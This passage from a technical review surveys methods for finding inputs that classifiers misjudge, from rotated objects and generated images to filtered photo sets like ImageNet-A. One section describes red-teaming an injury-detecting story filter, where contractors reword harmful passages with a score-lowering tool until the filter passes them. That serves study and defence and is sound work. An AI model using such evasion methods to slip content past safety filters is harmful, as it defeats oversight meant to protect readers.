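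The network classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of random poses. The same poses often caused errors for different objects. In one test with 15 four-wheeled vehicles, the network misclassified all 15 in 83% of the poses. Turning an object 8 to 10 degrees around one axis from a correctly classified pose was typically enough to cause an error.

These figures come from random sampling. Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label. Random sampling reached the chosen label in 78% of trials, and a search that estimated the gradient by nudging each parameter reached it in 92%. Search had a fairly small advantage, with only six parameters and errors almost everywhere.

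AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. But it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects, so the result is little evidence that the two networks share particular weaknesses.

Alcorn and colleagues did not ask people to label the random poses, and they describe classifying an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task. The objects' distance from the camera varied, and most of the network's correct answers were for closer objects. People would probably have failed on some of the distant objects too, so we can't conclude that 97% of the poses belong to the error set.

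*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) left the comparison with people to future work. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues then tested 24 people on 147 rendered images of 51 kinds of object, some upright and some rotated. For each image, the participants chose between two labels. With unlimited time, they got 98.9% of the rotated objects right. Five image classifiers averaged 99.6% on upright objects but only 67.1% on rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%.

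Ollikka and colleagues included 45 of the 96 rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. This choice exaggerates the gap between classifiers and people but doesn't account for all of it. On the other 51 images, the five classifiers averaged 80% accuracy, while people were still almost perfect. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random rotations, compared with 97% for Inception-v3, so failure rates depend heavily on the network and on how the testers sample poses.

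Among multimodal models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% on the rotated objects, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, so by 2024 at least one model was close to human accuracy on this task. People's accuracy on rotated objects fell to 88.4% when they saw each image for 150 milliseconds and to 69.8% at 40 milliseconds. This supports the objection that the 2021 tests on altered images gave people too little time, at least for rotated images.

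Models are better at detecting that an object has rotated than at judging how far. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source multimodal models were right 84.2% of the time about whether an object had turned. When they had to compare the turn with 90 degrees, they scored 37.1%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3%. Proprietary models did better but had the same weakness. The test doesn't ask what the object is, so a model could do badly on it and still name every object correctly.

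### Searching the whole scene

Shu and colleagues built an adversarial examiner that varies lighting and camera settings as well as the viewpoint. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on renderings of 55 kinds of object. For each kind, they chose the object that the network recognised most confidently and searched over nine scene parameters. With 100 possible values for each parameter, each object has 10¹⁸ possible scenes, too many to test one by one.

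They compared two search methods. Reinforcement learning gradually raises the chance of choosing parameter values that have led to low probabilities for the correct label. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scenes tested so far, then chooses a new scene for which the model predicts a failure or its prediction is very uncertain. The table gives the average probability that the networks assigned to the correct label.

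| Network | Search method | Before search | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| ResNet-34 | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |
| ResNet-34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |

Bayesian optimisation found weaknesses sooner, but reinforcement learning eventually found worse ones. Reinforcement learning had found none after 100 steps, so a tester who used it and could run only that many could have wrongly concluded that the networks were reliable.

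For one lamp, random sampling would have settled at a score of about 80%, while the search moved towards strong lighting, where the network failed. Both results can be correct, because random sampling measures performance on scenes in general and the search looks for the worst scenes it can reach.

Shu and colleagues also tested whether the search could find a known failure region. They trained a network without views from high above or far below, then searched viewpoints of a can for errors. The errors fell into two large regions, one above the can and one below. A tester could describe these regions in a sentence, which is much more useful than a list of failed images.

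The method assumes that people would recognise the object in every permitted scene, which is doubtful for some of the classes on which the networks did worst. It was especially easy to make the networks misclassify barrels and bowls because both look like plain round shapes from below, and people might confuse them too.

### Errors inside the training distribution

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, controlled the training data and so ruled out the explanation that networks fail on upside-down buses simply because they have rarely seen one. They rendered about half a million training images with camera and light settings drawn at random from fixed ranges, and drew the test images in the same way. Their method, CMA-Search, searches only within those ranges, using an evolution strategy like the one in the BigGAN search.

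Madan and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 that classified about 75% of new images correctly. They searched for errors starting from correctly classified images, and found one for 71% of them by moving the camera an average of 1.83% of its range. Changing the lights caused an error for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Moving the camera caused errors more often in a vision transformer, for 85% of images. The researchers didn't ask people to check the labels, but such small movements rarely hide what an object is.

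The ResNet's errors were spread over the whole range of camera positions, with no clear pattern. The views of the can from above and below formed recognisable groups, but in this case the developers could not have named a set of views to avoid. Search can therefore find many errors without finding a failure region that anyone can describe.

Kindermans and Staats had found far fewer errors in their restricted search of curve drawings. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since they trained on over a hundred times as many images and had a much more accurate network. In a simpler experiment, Madan and colleagues trained networks to separate points in two boxes that didn't overlap. Even networks with over 99% accuracy had errors near almost every point until the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed almost a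 hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions even ten million were not enough.

### From one error to a connected region

Ruiz and colleagues searched for failures in face verification, where a network decides whether two pictures show the same person. Their simulator drew a front view and a side view of one invented face, so the correct answer was always "same". With 100 random faces, the network was right 99% of the time, close to its 99.1% on real photographs. The researchers then ran 100 searches over 30 parameters for the shape and texture of the face, and the network was still right at the end of only 36 searches.

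That gives an attack success rate of 64%, which is the share of search attempts that ended in an error, not the share of faces on which the network would fail. In a harder test with 62 parameters, the search found 51 errors in 12,587 steps, and random sampling found one error in 1,000 samples. The search found errors about four times as often, but one error from random sampling is too few to establish that ratio.

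Ruiz and colleagues mapped an error region by starting from one error on a grid of parameter values and working outward until only correct answers surrounded the region. They tried this with one shape parameter and one texture parameter, and only one of four networks had an error region there. This is weak support for their hypothesis that errors usually lie in connected regions. The method also becomes impractical with many parameters, since ten grid values for each of 62 parameters would give 10⁶² points.

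The study offers better evidence that a simulator can expose weaknesses in networks trained on real photographs. Ruiz and colleagues trained one network without photographs of faces turned far to one side, and another without photographs of faces turned far to the other. In the simulator, each network did worst, relative to a normal network, on faces turned to the side missing from its training, though one also lost some accuracy on the opposite side.

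### DeepXplore, SINVAD and DeepJanus

Software testers have developed their own tools for generating images that a classifier gets wrong. One of these tools, DeepXplore, alters an existing picture by changing its brightness, adding a small patch of random pixels or brightening random squares. It chooses changes that cause an error and raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that the tests have activated. The original version searched for inputs on which several networks disagreed.

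SINVAD searches the latent codes of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compresses images into codes and turns codes back into images. One version adds a random number to a single element of the code and keeps the change if the score improves. Another uses a genetic algorithm that rejects images that still get the original label and ranks the rest by how close their codes are to the original's, closest first.

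DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit. It looks for a varied set of errors close to the frontier where the classifier's label changes.

In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) showed more than 500 people SINVAD's digits and letters, along with images made by two searches that change pixels. All the images were close to the classifier's decision boundary. Participants rated how strongly each image resembled the two most likely labels and found SINVAD's images the most confusing.

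Kang and colleagues take the ambiguity of SINVAD's images as evidence that it searches realistic images. A pixel search can make a network misclassify an obvious 7 by adding faint noise, but a search limited to realistic digits has to produce something between a 7 and a 9. This is a reasonable argument for realism, but the ambiguity is a drawback for finding errors, because an image that could be either digit has no clear human label for the classifier to contradict.

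### How many generated errors people confirm

Riccio and Tonella compared these three tools with DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to pixels, and Feature Perturbations, which changes the early layers of an image generator. They tested whether each tool could make a classifier fail on 100 handwritten 5s, 100 house-number 5s and 20 ImageNet pizzas, except that they didn't use DeepJanus on the pizzas because they found no good way to describe complex photographs with curves.

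Two people judged every image. The first figure in each table cell is the share of images that both accepted as valid, excluding images on which they disagreed. The second is the share of those valid images that kept the original label.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
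| SINVAD | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

On handwritten digits, the tools that changed pixels or strokes almost always kept the label, while the two that used generators changed it nearly half the time. House numbers were harder for every tool. Feature Perturbations kept the label on all 20 pizza images, but with so few images the true rate of changed labels could be as high as 14%.

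Riccio and Tonella also tried to replace the human judges with automated validators. A validator reconstructs an image using a VAE trained on the classifier's training data and rejects the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often, about 88% of the time, because people accepted most of the images. The validators also do not check whether the label has changed.

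Many of the validators' mistakes involved images that looked different from the training data but were still readable. DeepJanus generated house numbers in black and white. People recognised 46 of them as digits, but both validators rejected all 46.

Maryam and colleagues ran the loop described above with VAEs, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They started from 100 latent codes per generator and task, dropped those whose images the classifier already misclassified, and had 364 people judge the results. An error reported by the search counted as confirmed if two judges agreed that the image was valid and still had its original label. The table shows how many of the reported errors were confirmed, using the larger of two starting step sizes.

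| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The search changed the classifier's label for at least 97% of the starting images in every case, but people confirmed only 363 of the 1,104 errors, about a third. On house numbers, the diffusion model had an attack success rate of 100%, but people confirmed 4 of its 95 errors. An attack success rate can therefore be almost meaningless for this kind of search without human checks.

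Diffusion models did much better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on digits. They were also slow, taking one to two seconds per image, while the other generators took at most about 0.02 seconds. Taking smaller steps in the search did not reliably preserve more labels.

### What realism rules out

Stronger realism constraints make it more likely that a classifier will receive images like the generated ones when in use. A patch of random pixels rarely appears in a photograph unless the camera is broken, so Riccio and Tonella consider DeepXplore and DLFuzz more relevant to security than to everyday reliability. Both tools also stay close to their starting images, leaving most other valid images untested.

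A generator can move further, but only among images that it has learned to produce. Maryam and colleagues trained their VAEs and GANs on the same images as the classifiers, so the generators and classifiers share any gaps in that data. If the images include no overturned buses, the generator is unlikely to produce one, and the search will miss a failure that Alcorn and colleagues found easily with a renderer. Filtering the results with a validator trained on the same data makes this worse, because the validator tends to discard unfamiliar images that people can still recognise.

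Renderers avoid this gap. They can show a bus from any angle, but only if someone has built a 3D model of it, and the studies of poses used plain backgrounds. Madan and colleagues instead worked from ImageNet photographs, using a network that estimates how a scene would look if the camera moved slightly. Their search found errors in both a ResNet-18 and CLIP. Some of the new views were blurred, and the researchers had to leave those out.

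## Searching collections of real images

Testers can search existing photographs instead of generating or rendering images. The classifier labels every photograph in a large collection, which takes little effort, and a scoring rule picks out the most likely errors for people to check. Because the photographs are real, there is no question of whether such images could occur in practice. Some may still be invalid tests, because they show several objects or nothing from the classifier's list. The search also misses any failure that the collection doesn't contain. Human labelling takes most of the effort, so the methods differ mostly in how they select images for people to check.

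### The maximum discrepancy competition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, compared eleven ImageNet classifiers using photographs on which two of them confidently gave very different labels. Their method follows the same principle as controversial stimuli, but selects images instead of synthesising them. The researchers downloaded 168,000 photographs from Flickr, covering 200 ImageNet classes. They used only photographs uploaded after 2013, to keep the collection separate from ImageNet, and did not label or clean them beforehand.

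Two classifiers can disagree trivially, for example about the breed of a dog. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how far apart two labels are in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. Each link has a weight, which halves with every level down. The distance between two labels is the sum of the weights along the shortest path between them, so labels that separate near the top of the hierarchy are far apart. A drake and an American coot, both water birds, are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart.

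Eleven classifiers make 55 pairs. For each pair, the researchers kept only photographs that both classifiers labelled with a confidence of at least 0.8, since a low-confidence mistake probably lies near a decision boundary and reveals less about what the classifier has learned wrongly. They then took the 30 photographs with the largest distance between the two labels, allowing at most three with the same predicted label. This gave 1,650 images. Five graduate students in computer vision judged whether each image contained the object predicted by the first classifier and whether it contained the object predicted by the second. The researchers used the majority answer to each question.

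In 53.5% of the images, one classifier was right and the other wrong, which is the most useful outcome for ranking them. In 32.9%, both were right because the photograph contained both objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. In the remaining 13.6%, both were wrong, so about two-thirds of the labelling effort went to images on which at least one classifier was wrong. Because choosing among 1,000 classes is difficult, the students did not have to say what the images that both classifiers got wrong showed. Some of these images may therefore contain nothing from the list and be invalid inputs.

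To rank the classifiers, Wang and colleagues gave each one a score r that satisfies

rᵢ ∝ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ / aⱼᵢ) × rⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of the images chosen for the pair i and j that classifier i got right. If one classifier is right on 20 of the 30 images and the other on 10, the ratio is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying the ratio by the other classifier's score makes outperforming a strong classifier count for more.

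| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet rank | Competition rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL-ResNeXt101 | 85.44% | 1 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.48% | 2 | 1 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.74% | 3 | 7 |
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.51% | 4 | 4 |
| SENet154 | 81.30% | 5 | 3 |
| WRN101-2 | 78.85% | 6 | 6 |
| SE-ResNet-101 | 78.40% | 7 | 5 |
| ResNeXt101 | 78.19% | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37% | 9 | 10 |
| VGG16BN | 73.36% | 10 | 9 |
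| ResNet34 | 73.31% | 11 | 11 |

The two rankings are similar, with a reported rank correlation of 0.89 (the ranks in the table give 0.87). ImageNet accuracy was therefore a good predictor of which classifiers did better on these harder photographs. The main exception is PNASNet-5-Large, which fell four places. VGG16BN also finished above ResNet101, despite having an ImageNet accuracy four percentage points lower.

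The smaller changes may be due to chance. Each classifier's position depends on 300 labelled images, and Wang and colleagues give no error bars. They found that the ranking hardly changed once they used more than 15 images per pair, but the smaller sets were part of the larger one, so this isn't an independent check.

The images also showed what kinds of mistakes the classifiers make. Some confidently reported objects that weren't there because the image contained things that usually appear with them. For example, they reported a snorkel in an underwater scene and a toaster beside toasted bread. Many failed on unusual examples, such as manhole covers that were partly hidden or in rare colours. A tester can base further searches on descriptions like these, but not on a change in rank.

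The competition compares classifiers with each other and doesn't estimate how often any of them is wrong. It does limit how much labelling people have to do. Adding a twelfth classifier would mean labelling 330 more images, 30 for each of the 11 existing classifiers, and searching a billion photographs would require no more labels than searching 168,000.

### Confident predictions that change too easily

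A tester with only one classifier can't compare its predictions with another's, and checking only the least confident predictions misses confident errors. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) proposed having people check the confident predictions that a slight alteration to the image can change.

The search first uses an existing method, the Boundary Attack, to estimate how much each photograph has to change before the classifier gives it a different label. The attack starts from a heavily altered copy that already gets another label. It then moves the copy back towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the new label in place. It needs no access to the classifier's internals.

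Overturning a more confident prediction usually takes a larger change to the image, so Bennette and colleagues fitted a curve showing the typical change at each confidence level. An image's adversarial distance is the change it needed minus the change the curve predicts. People label the images with the lowest values first. They see only the original photographs, so it doesn't matter whether the altered copies preserve the human label.

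A prediction that is easy to overturn may depend on a fragile pattern that people would not use. In one example, the classifier labelled a dog as a cat, apparently because of a light-coloured hand. After a slight change to the image, it switched to "dog" and seemed to rely on the dark nose, which was also visible in the original image.

To measure the yield, the researchers compared the errors found with the number that the classifier's own confidence would predict:

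discovery ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − p)

Here p is the classifier's confidence in each prediction that people check. Fifty predictions made with 90% confidence should include five errors, so finding ten gives a ratio of 2. A search can't raise this ratio just by choosing uncertain predictions, because choosing them also raises the expected number of errors.

Bennette and colleagues tested the method on three sets of photographs, using a classifier with a deliberate weakness for each. They trained a cat-and-dog classifier without black cats, trained a face classifier on colour images but tested it on grey ones, and trained a footwear classifier for too long. They ran each search 1,000 times, drawing 2,000 images at random each time and checking 50 of them.

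On cats and dogs, the adversarial distance search had a ratio of about 4 after 20 images and still above 2 after 50, while random sampling stayed close to 1. Both methods picked images of similar confidence, so the search found roughly four times as many errors as random sampling in the first 20 images and over twice as many in the first 50. On faces, the classifier was generally overconfident, so even random sampling reached almost 2, but the search was again higher.

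Checking the least confident predictions found more errors in total than this search did, so it is the better starting point for a tester who wants as many errors as possible. Adversarial distance is more useful for finding errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

The first errors found among the cats and dogs were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which the classifier had labelled as cats. Someone can describe this failure region, and it fits the missing black cats. But the researchers had created the weakness deliberately, and one that arises by accident may be harder to recognise from a few examples.

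Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, extended the method to other data. They trained a neural network to imitate the classifier's confidence and used that network's gradients to find the changes. They tested the method on sentences, speech sounds and yeast proteins. On the sentences, where the classifier was hardly overconfident, the ratio was only about 1, but random sampling and the other searches did worse. The ratio was about 2 on speech sounds and higher on yeast at first. In both studies, the ratio tended to fall or level off as people checked more items, so the early yield overstates what a longer search would find. The researchers had not tried the method on classifiers with adversarial training.

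### People searching Open Images

People can also choose the images themselves. CATS4ML, a public competition that ran online for four months, asked participants to search Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs. Software had assigned most of the labels, and people had checked only a small share of them. The organisers rewarded participants for finding images that models had misclassified, according to *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, Google Research's summary of the competition.

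*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which ten people submitted more than 14,000 pairs of an image and a label that they thought the software had got wrong. The competition covered 23 labels, including bird, muffin, canoe, nurse and funeral. The organisers removed invalid entries and duplicates, which left 10,668 pairs.

Parrish and colleagues had six of Google's image classifiers label every pair. Forty-one paid raters in the United States, India and Canada also judged whether the labels fitted the images, with 19 raters for each pair. A second group of 56 raters, with 14 for each pair, then judged 8,326 pairs on which at least one model disagreed with the first group's majority or the first group was divided. The researchers accepted a verdict if at least 66% of the answers agreed. By this rule, the label fitted in 4,300 cases (40.3%)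 and did not fit in 2,264 (21.2%). The other 4,104 (38.5%) were ambiguous.

At least one model disagreed with the human verdict on 72.8% of the 6,564 clear cases, and all six disagreed with it on 710 (10.8%). If the ambiguous pairs are counted as failures of the search, people confirmed an error by at least one model in about 45% of the submissions. Nobody checked a random sample of Open Images for comparison, so it isn't clear how much better the participants did than random selection would have.

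The raters also chose reasons for the errors from a list. The figures below count a reason if at least a quarter of the raters chose it, and an error can have more than one reason.

| Reason for the error | All rated errors (4,671) | Errors by all six models (710) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual example of the object | 38% | 33% |
| Misleading background | 28% | 30% |
| Resemblance to another object | 23% | 55% |

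Images that resembled another class, such as a bat that looks like a bird, were much more common among the errors that all six models shared. A search for disagreement between the models would miss these errors. But the six models were all versions of one network design, so unrelated classifiers might share fewer errors.

Many pairs were ambiguous partly because of the labels, since a photograph seldom proves that someone in a white coat is a physician. But even "bird" was ambiguous in more than half of its 2,781 pairs, which included paintings, mascots and roast chickens. When the second group of raters had to say whether a machine's answer was correct, instead of whether the label fitted, the overall verdict changed for 35.8% of the pairs. Nearly all of these moved into or out of the ambiguous group, and only 15 changed from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. Clear verdicts are therefore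 fairly dependable, but their number depends on how the testers word the question.

### ImageNet-A

Users of photo websites tag their own pictures, and these tags serve as rough labels. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used them to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. They used adversarial filtering, which means choosing test items by removing those that a particular model gets right.

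The researchers downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a glaring mistake. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each picture. The researchers discarded the picture if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They kept at most 15 pictures showing the same confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, and then selected clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures. The first filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those.

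The researchers estimated that the graduate students who built ImageNet-A could classify about 90% of its images. Ordinary classifiers reach at least 90% accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. The filter had removed nearly every image that such a network classifies correctly, so this score doesn't measure accuracy on photographs in general.

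Some errors had recognisable causes. The networks mistook hummingbird feeders for hummingbirds and associated snow with shovels. But when Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four-fifths of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the remaining fifth stayed below 2%. Either the errors had too little in common for the network to learn from them, or several thousand pictures were too few to learn from.

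### Bias against the filtering model

A test set made from one model's failures is biased against that model and probably against similar ones. Another model may score higher because it makes different mistakes, even if it makes just as many overall.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports signs of this in 204 ImageNet models. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet's ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On test sets collected without a filter, accuracy fell less at first, but better models closed the gap much more slowly. Taori and colleagues concluded that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for existing types of model. They cite Swag, a filtered test of common-sense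 reasoning in text, on which the best model scored 59% when the test was released. Two months later BERT, a new language model, scored 86%, slightly above a human expert's 85%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection more directly by changing the filter. They used each of 18 language models in turn to remove easy items from four text datasets, then scored all 18 on the remaining items. Stronger filters made the tests harder for every model, but scores fell most for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter. The ranking also changed with the filter. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none exceeded 45% after the strongest filter. The scores were so close together that a few items could change a model's rank.

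Hendrycks and colleagues reply that networks not used to select the images also misclassify most of them. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. Older, weaker networks such as AlexNet also scored low, but this adds little support because they would do badly on any set that is hard for ResNet-50. DeiT-base is better evidence because it has a different design and still misclassified most of the images. But it was trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and it scored well above the 6.05% of ResNet-152, a larger version of the ResNet-50 used to select the images. The images therefore reveal weaknesses that many classifiers share, but exaggerate how badly ResNets compare with other designs.

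Wang and colleagues found that VGG16BN and ResNet34 give the same wrong label to 3,149 of the 7,500 images. Their own competition could not have selected those images for that pair, but filtering with ResNet-50 found them.

### Recent scores and a new filter

ImageNet-A is no longer hard for the best models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% accuracy for its largest model, and 90.5% and 90.2% for two others, slightly above the rough human estimate. Five models listed in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) scored between 69.3% and 87.3%. All of them learned to match images with text instead of training only on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Their training data may have included pictures from ImageNet-A or very similar ones.

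Smaller models still score much lower on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. SigLIP-B/16, with about a twentieth of the largest Perception Encoder's parameters, scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 45.1% on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 has almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76%, but scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Some of the gap between the two models on ImageNet-A must come from the filter's bias and some from SigLIP's much broader training data, but these scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

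Testers could rerun the filter with a current model, but they would have to check more pictures for each real error they found. The filter keeps every picture on which the model and the user's tag disagree, including those with a wrong tag. If 200 of 10,000 tags are wrong, a model that misclassifies 10% of the correctly tagged pictures leaves about 1,180 for people to check, of which 17% have wrong tags. With a model that misclassifies only 1%, about 300 remain, and two-thirds of them have wrong tags. Ambiguous pictures accumulate in the same way. Phang and colleagues found that their filters kept a disproportionate number of items on which the original annotators had disagreed.

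## People writing inputs that text classifiers get wrong

A search of existing photographs can only find errors on images in the collection, but people can write whatever text they want to test and judge its label as they write. Their judgement matters because a small edit can reverse a text's meaning. Deleting "nearly" from "She nearly broke her arm" turns it into a statement that she broke her arm, while rewording the whole sentence may leave its meaning unchanged. Limiting the number of changed words is therefore a less reliable way to preserve labels than the 8/255 budget for images, which preserves the label of most images.

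Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that most automated searches for text that classifiers get wrong either use tasks for which a program can check the answer, or make small changes to a text and assume that its label stays the same. Their own task had no automatic source of correct answers. They tried training a language model to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed. They wanted harmful passages that one classifier had missed, but often one classifier had instead flagged a harmless passage. The model's passages were also too similar to each other, and the researchers relied mainly on people instead.

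### An injury filter tested in two ways

Ziegler and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a system that continues stories. A language model takes three sentences of fan fiction and generates a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence describes someone being injured, and the system discards the sentence if the estimate is too high. Injuries include illness, death and any physical harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. A sentence also counts if it shows that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected.

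The researchers set the limit at about 0.2%, where the filter discarded roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers liked the remaining sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

They trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages and then improved it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but received a low score from the classifier.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless.
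3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, listing first those that would lower the score most.

After each round, people labelled the new passages, and the researchers trained a new classifier on them. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary passages each time, so all four classifiers learned from the same amount of text.

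The fixed test set contained 100,033 randomly sampled passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. On this test, three rounds of adversarial training made no difference. The first classifier missed two of the injurious passages, and the classifiers from the successive rounds missed three, two and two.

But the test could hardly have shown one. With two misses, the 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test would usually fail to detect even a halving of the rate. The errors were slightly more informative than the count. Both classifiers missed a hint that someone had died in the past. The first also missed a fairly plain mention of a death, and the last missed a remark that a character hadn't looked well, which could have meant he was drunk.

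### Time to failure

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long people needed to find a new error:

time to failure = total time spent searching / number of confirmed errors

Contractors started from a passage that contained an injury and edited it until its score fell below the filter's limit. In one recorded attack on an intermediate classifier, this took 23 minutes and lowered the score from 67% to 0.2%. Two other contractors then checked whether the passage still contained an injury, and a third settled any disagreement.

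In the main comparison, contractors used the writing tool, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them a classifier each day without revealing which one. The contractors clocked in and out, and the website clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. A smaller experiment compared searches with and without the tool. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Search method | First classifier | Last classifier | Increase |
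|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) | 2.2 times |
| With the writing tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) | 2 times |

Search therefore revealed a difference between two classifiers that had scored equally on the fixed test. The result also shows how much evidence a failed search gives that a classifier is reliable. If errors turn up at a steady average rate, the chance of finding none in t minutes is e^(−t/T), where T is the average time to failure. An unaided contractor searching for an hour would then have about a one in four chance of finding no errors in the last classifier, even though it does make errors. With the tool, the chance would be about one in ten.

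Time to failure depends on who searches, what tools they have, which passages they start from and what counts as an error, so it is not an error rate. The tool cut the time for the first classifier from 20 minutes to 13, although the classifier had not changed. A doubled time also does not mean that half of the errors have gone, since the remaining ones may be harder to find by the usual methods. The measure is most useful for comparing classifiers under the same conditions.

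The last classifier caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions, so testing it only on those passages would have made it look much safer than it was. New passages written against it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which means that most of its remaining failures had been there from the start and were not created by adversarial training. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported that defences of language models had similarly done well on fixed sets of attacks but did badly against attacks that adapted to them.

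### How serious the remaining errors were

One of the researchers rated ten passages per classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity), without knowing which classifier had misclassified each passage. The passages that later classifiers got wrong were somewhat less severe. The most severe passage for the first classifier stated that a character had lost a hand, while the most severe for the last only implied that a character's father was dead.

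Ten passages and one rater are not much evidence, and many of the passages were borderline. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attack passages, compared with 0.4% of the random ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, they also had no "unsure" option, so some doubtful cases were counted as confirmed injuries. Borderline passages were especially common in attacks on the more robust classifiers. The time these contractors needed to find a clear injury may therefore have more than doubled.

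Other people could still find clear injuries that the last classifier missed. One researcher, using the same tool, spent about an hour and produced a passage in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The contractors' results, which had suggested that mostly vague and indirect injuries remained, reflected the contractors' approach as much as the classifier.

The team later said that its first public account had been too positive. It had hoped for a filter that never let an injury through, as far as anyone could tell, but the final version still failed on random passages and on some blatant ones. The researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the attack passages' style. Many contractors had reused a few simple tricks, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting passages with the tool. If the suspicion is right, the longer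 search times partly measure resistance to those tricks. The team did not rule out adversarial training, because better training choices might have produced a better filter.

### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and much larger project, also alternated between human search and retraining. It studied natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Online workers received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the classifier would get wrong. They saw the classifier's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. An error counted as confirmed if at least two other people agreed on the correct label.

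The first round targeted BERT, a language model from 2018. The next two rounds targeted groups of RoBERTa models, a stronger successor to BERT. These models had also trained on the statements from earlier rounds. The table gives errors as a share of all statements collected.

| Round | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average attempts | Minutes per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BERT) | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
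| 2 (RoBERTa) | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 (RoBERTa), all passages | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 3 (RoBERTa), Wikipedia only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 5.6 |

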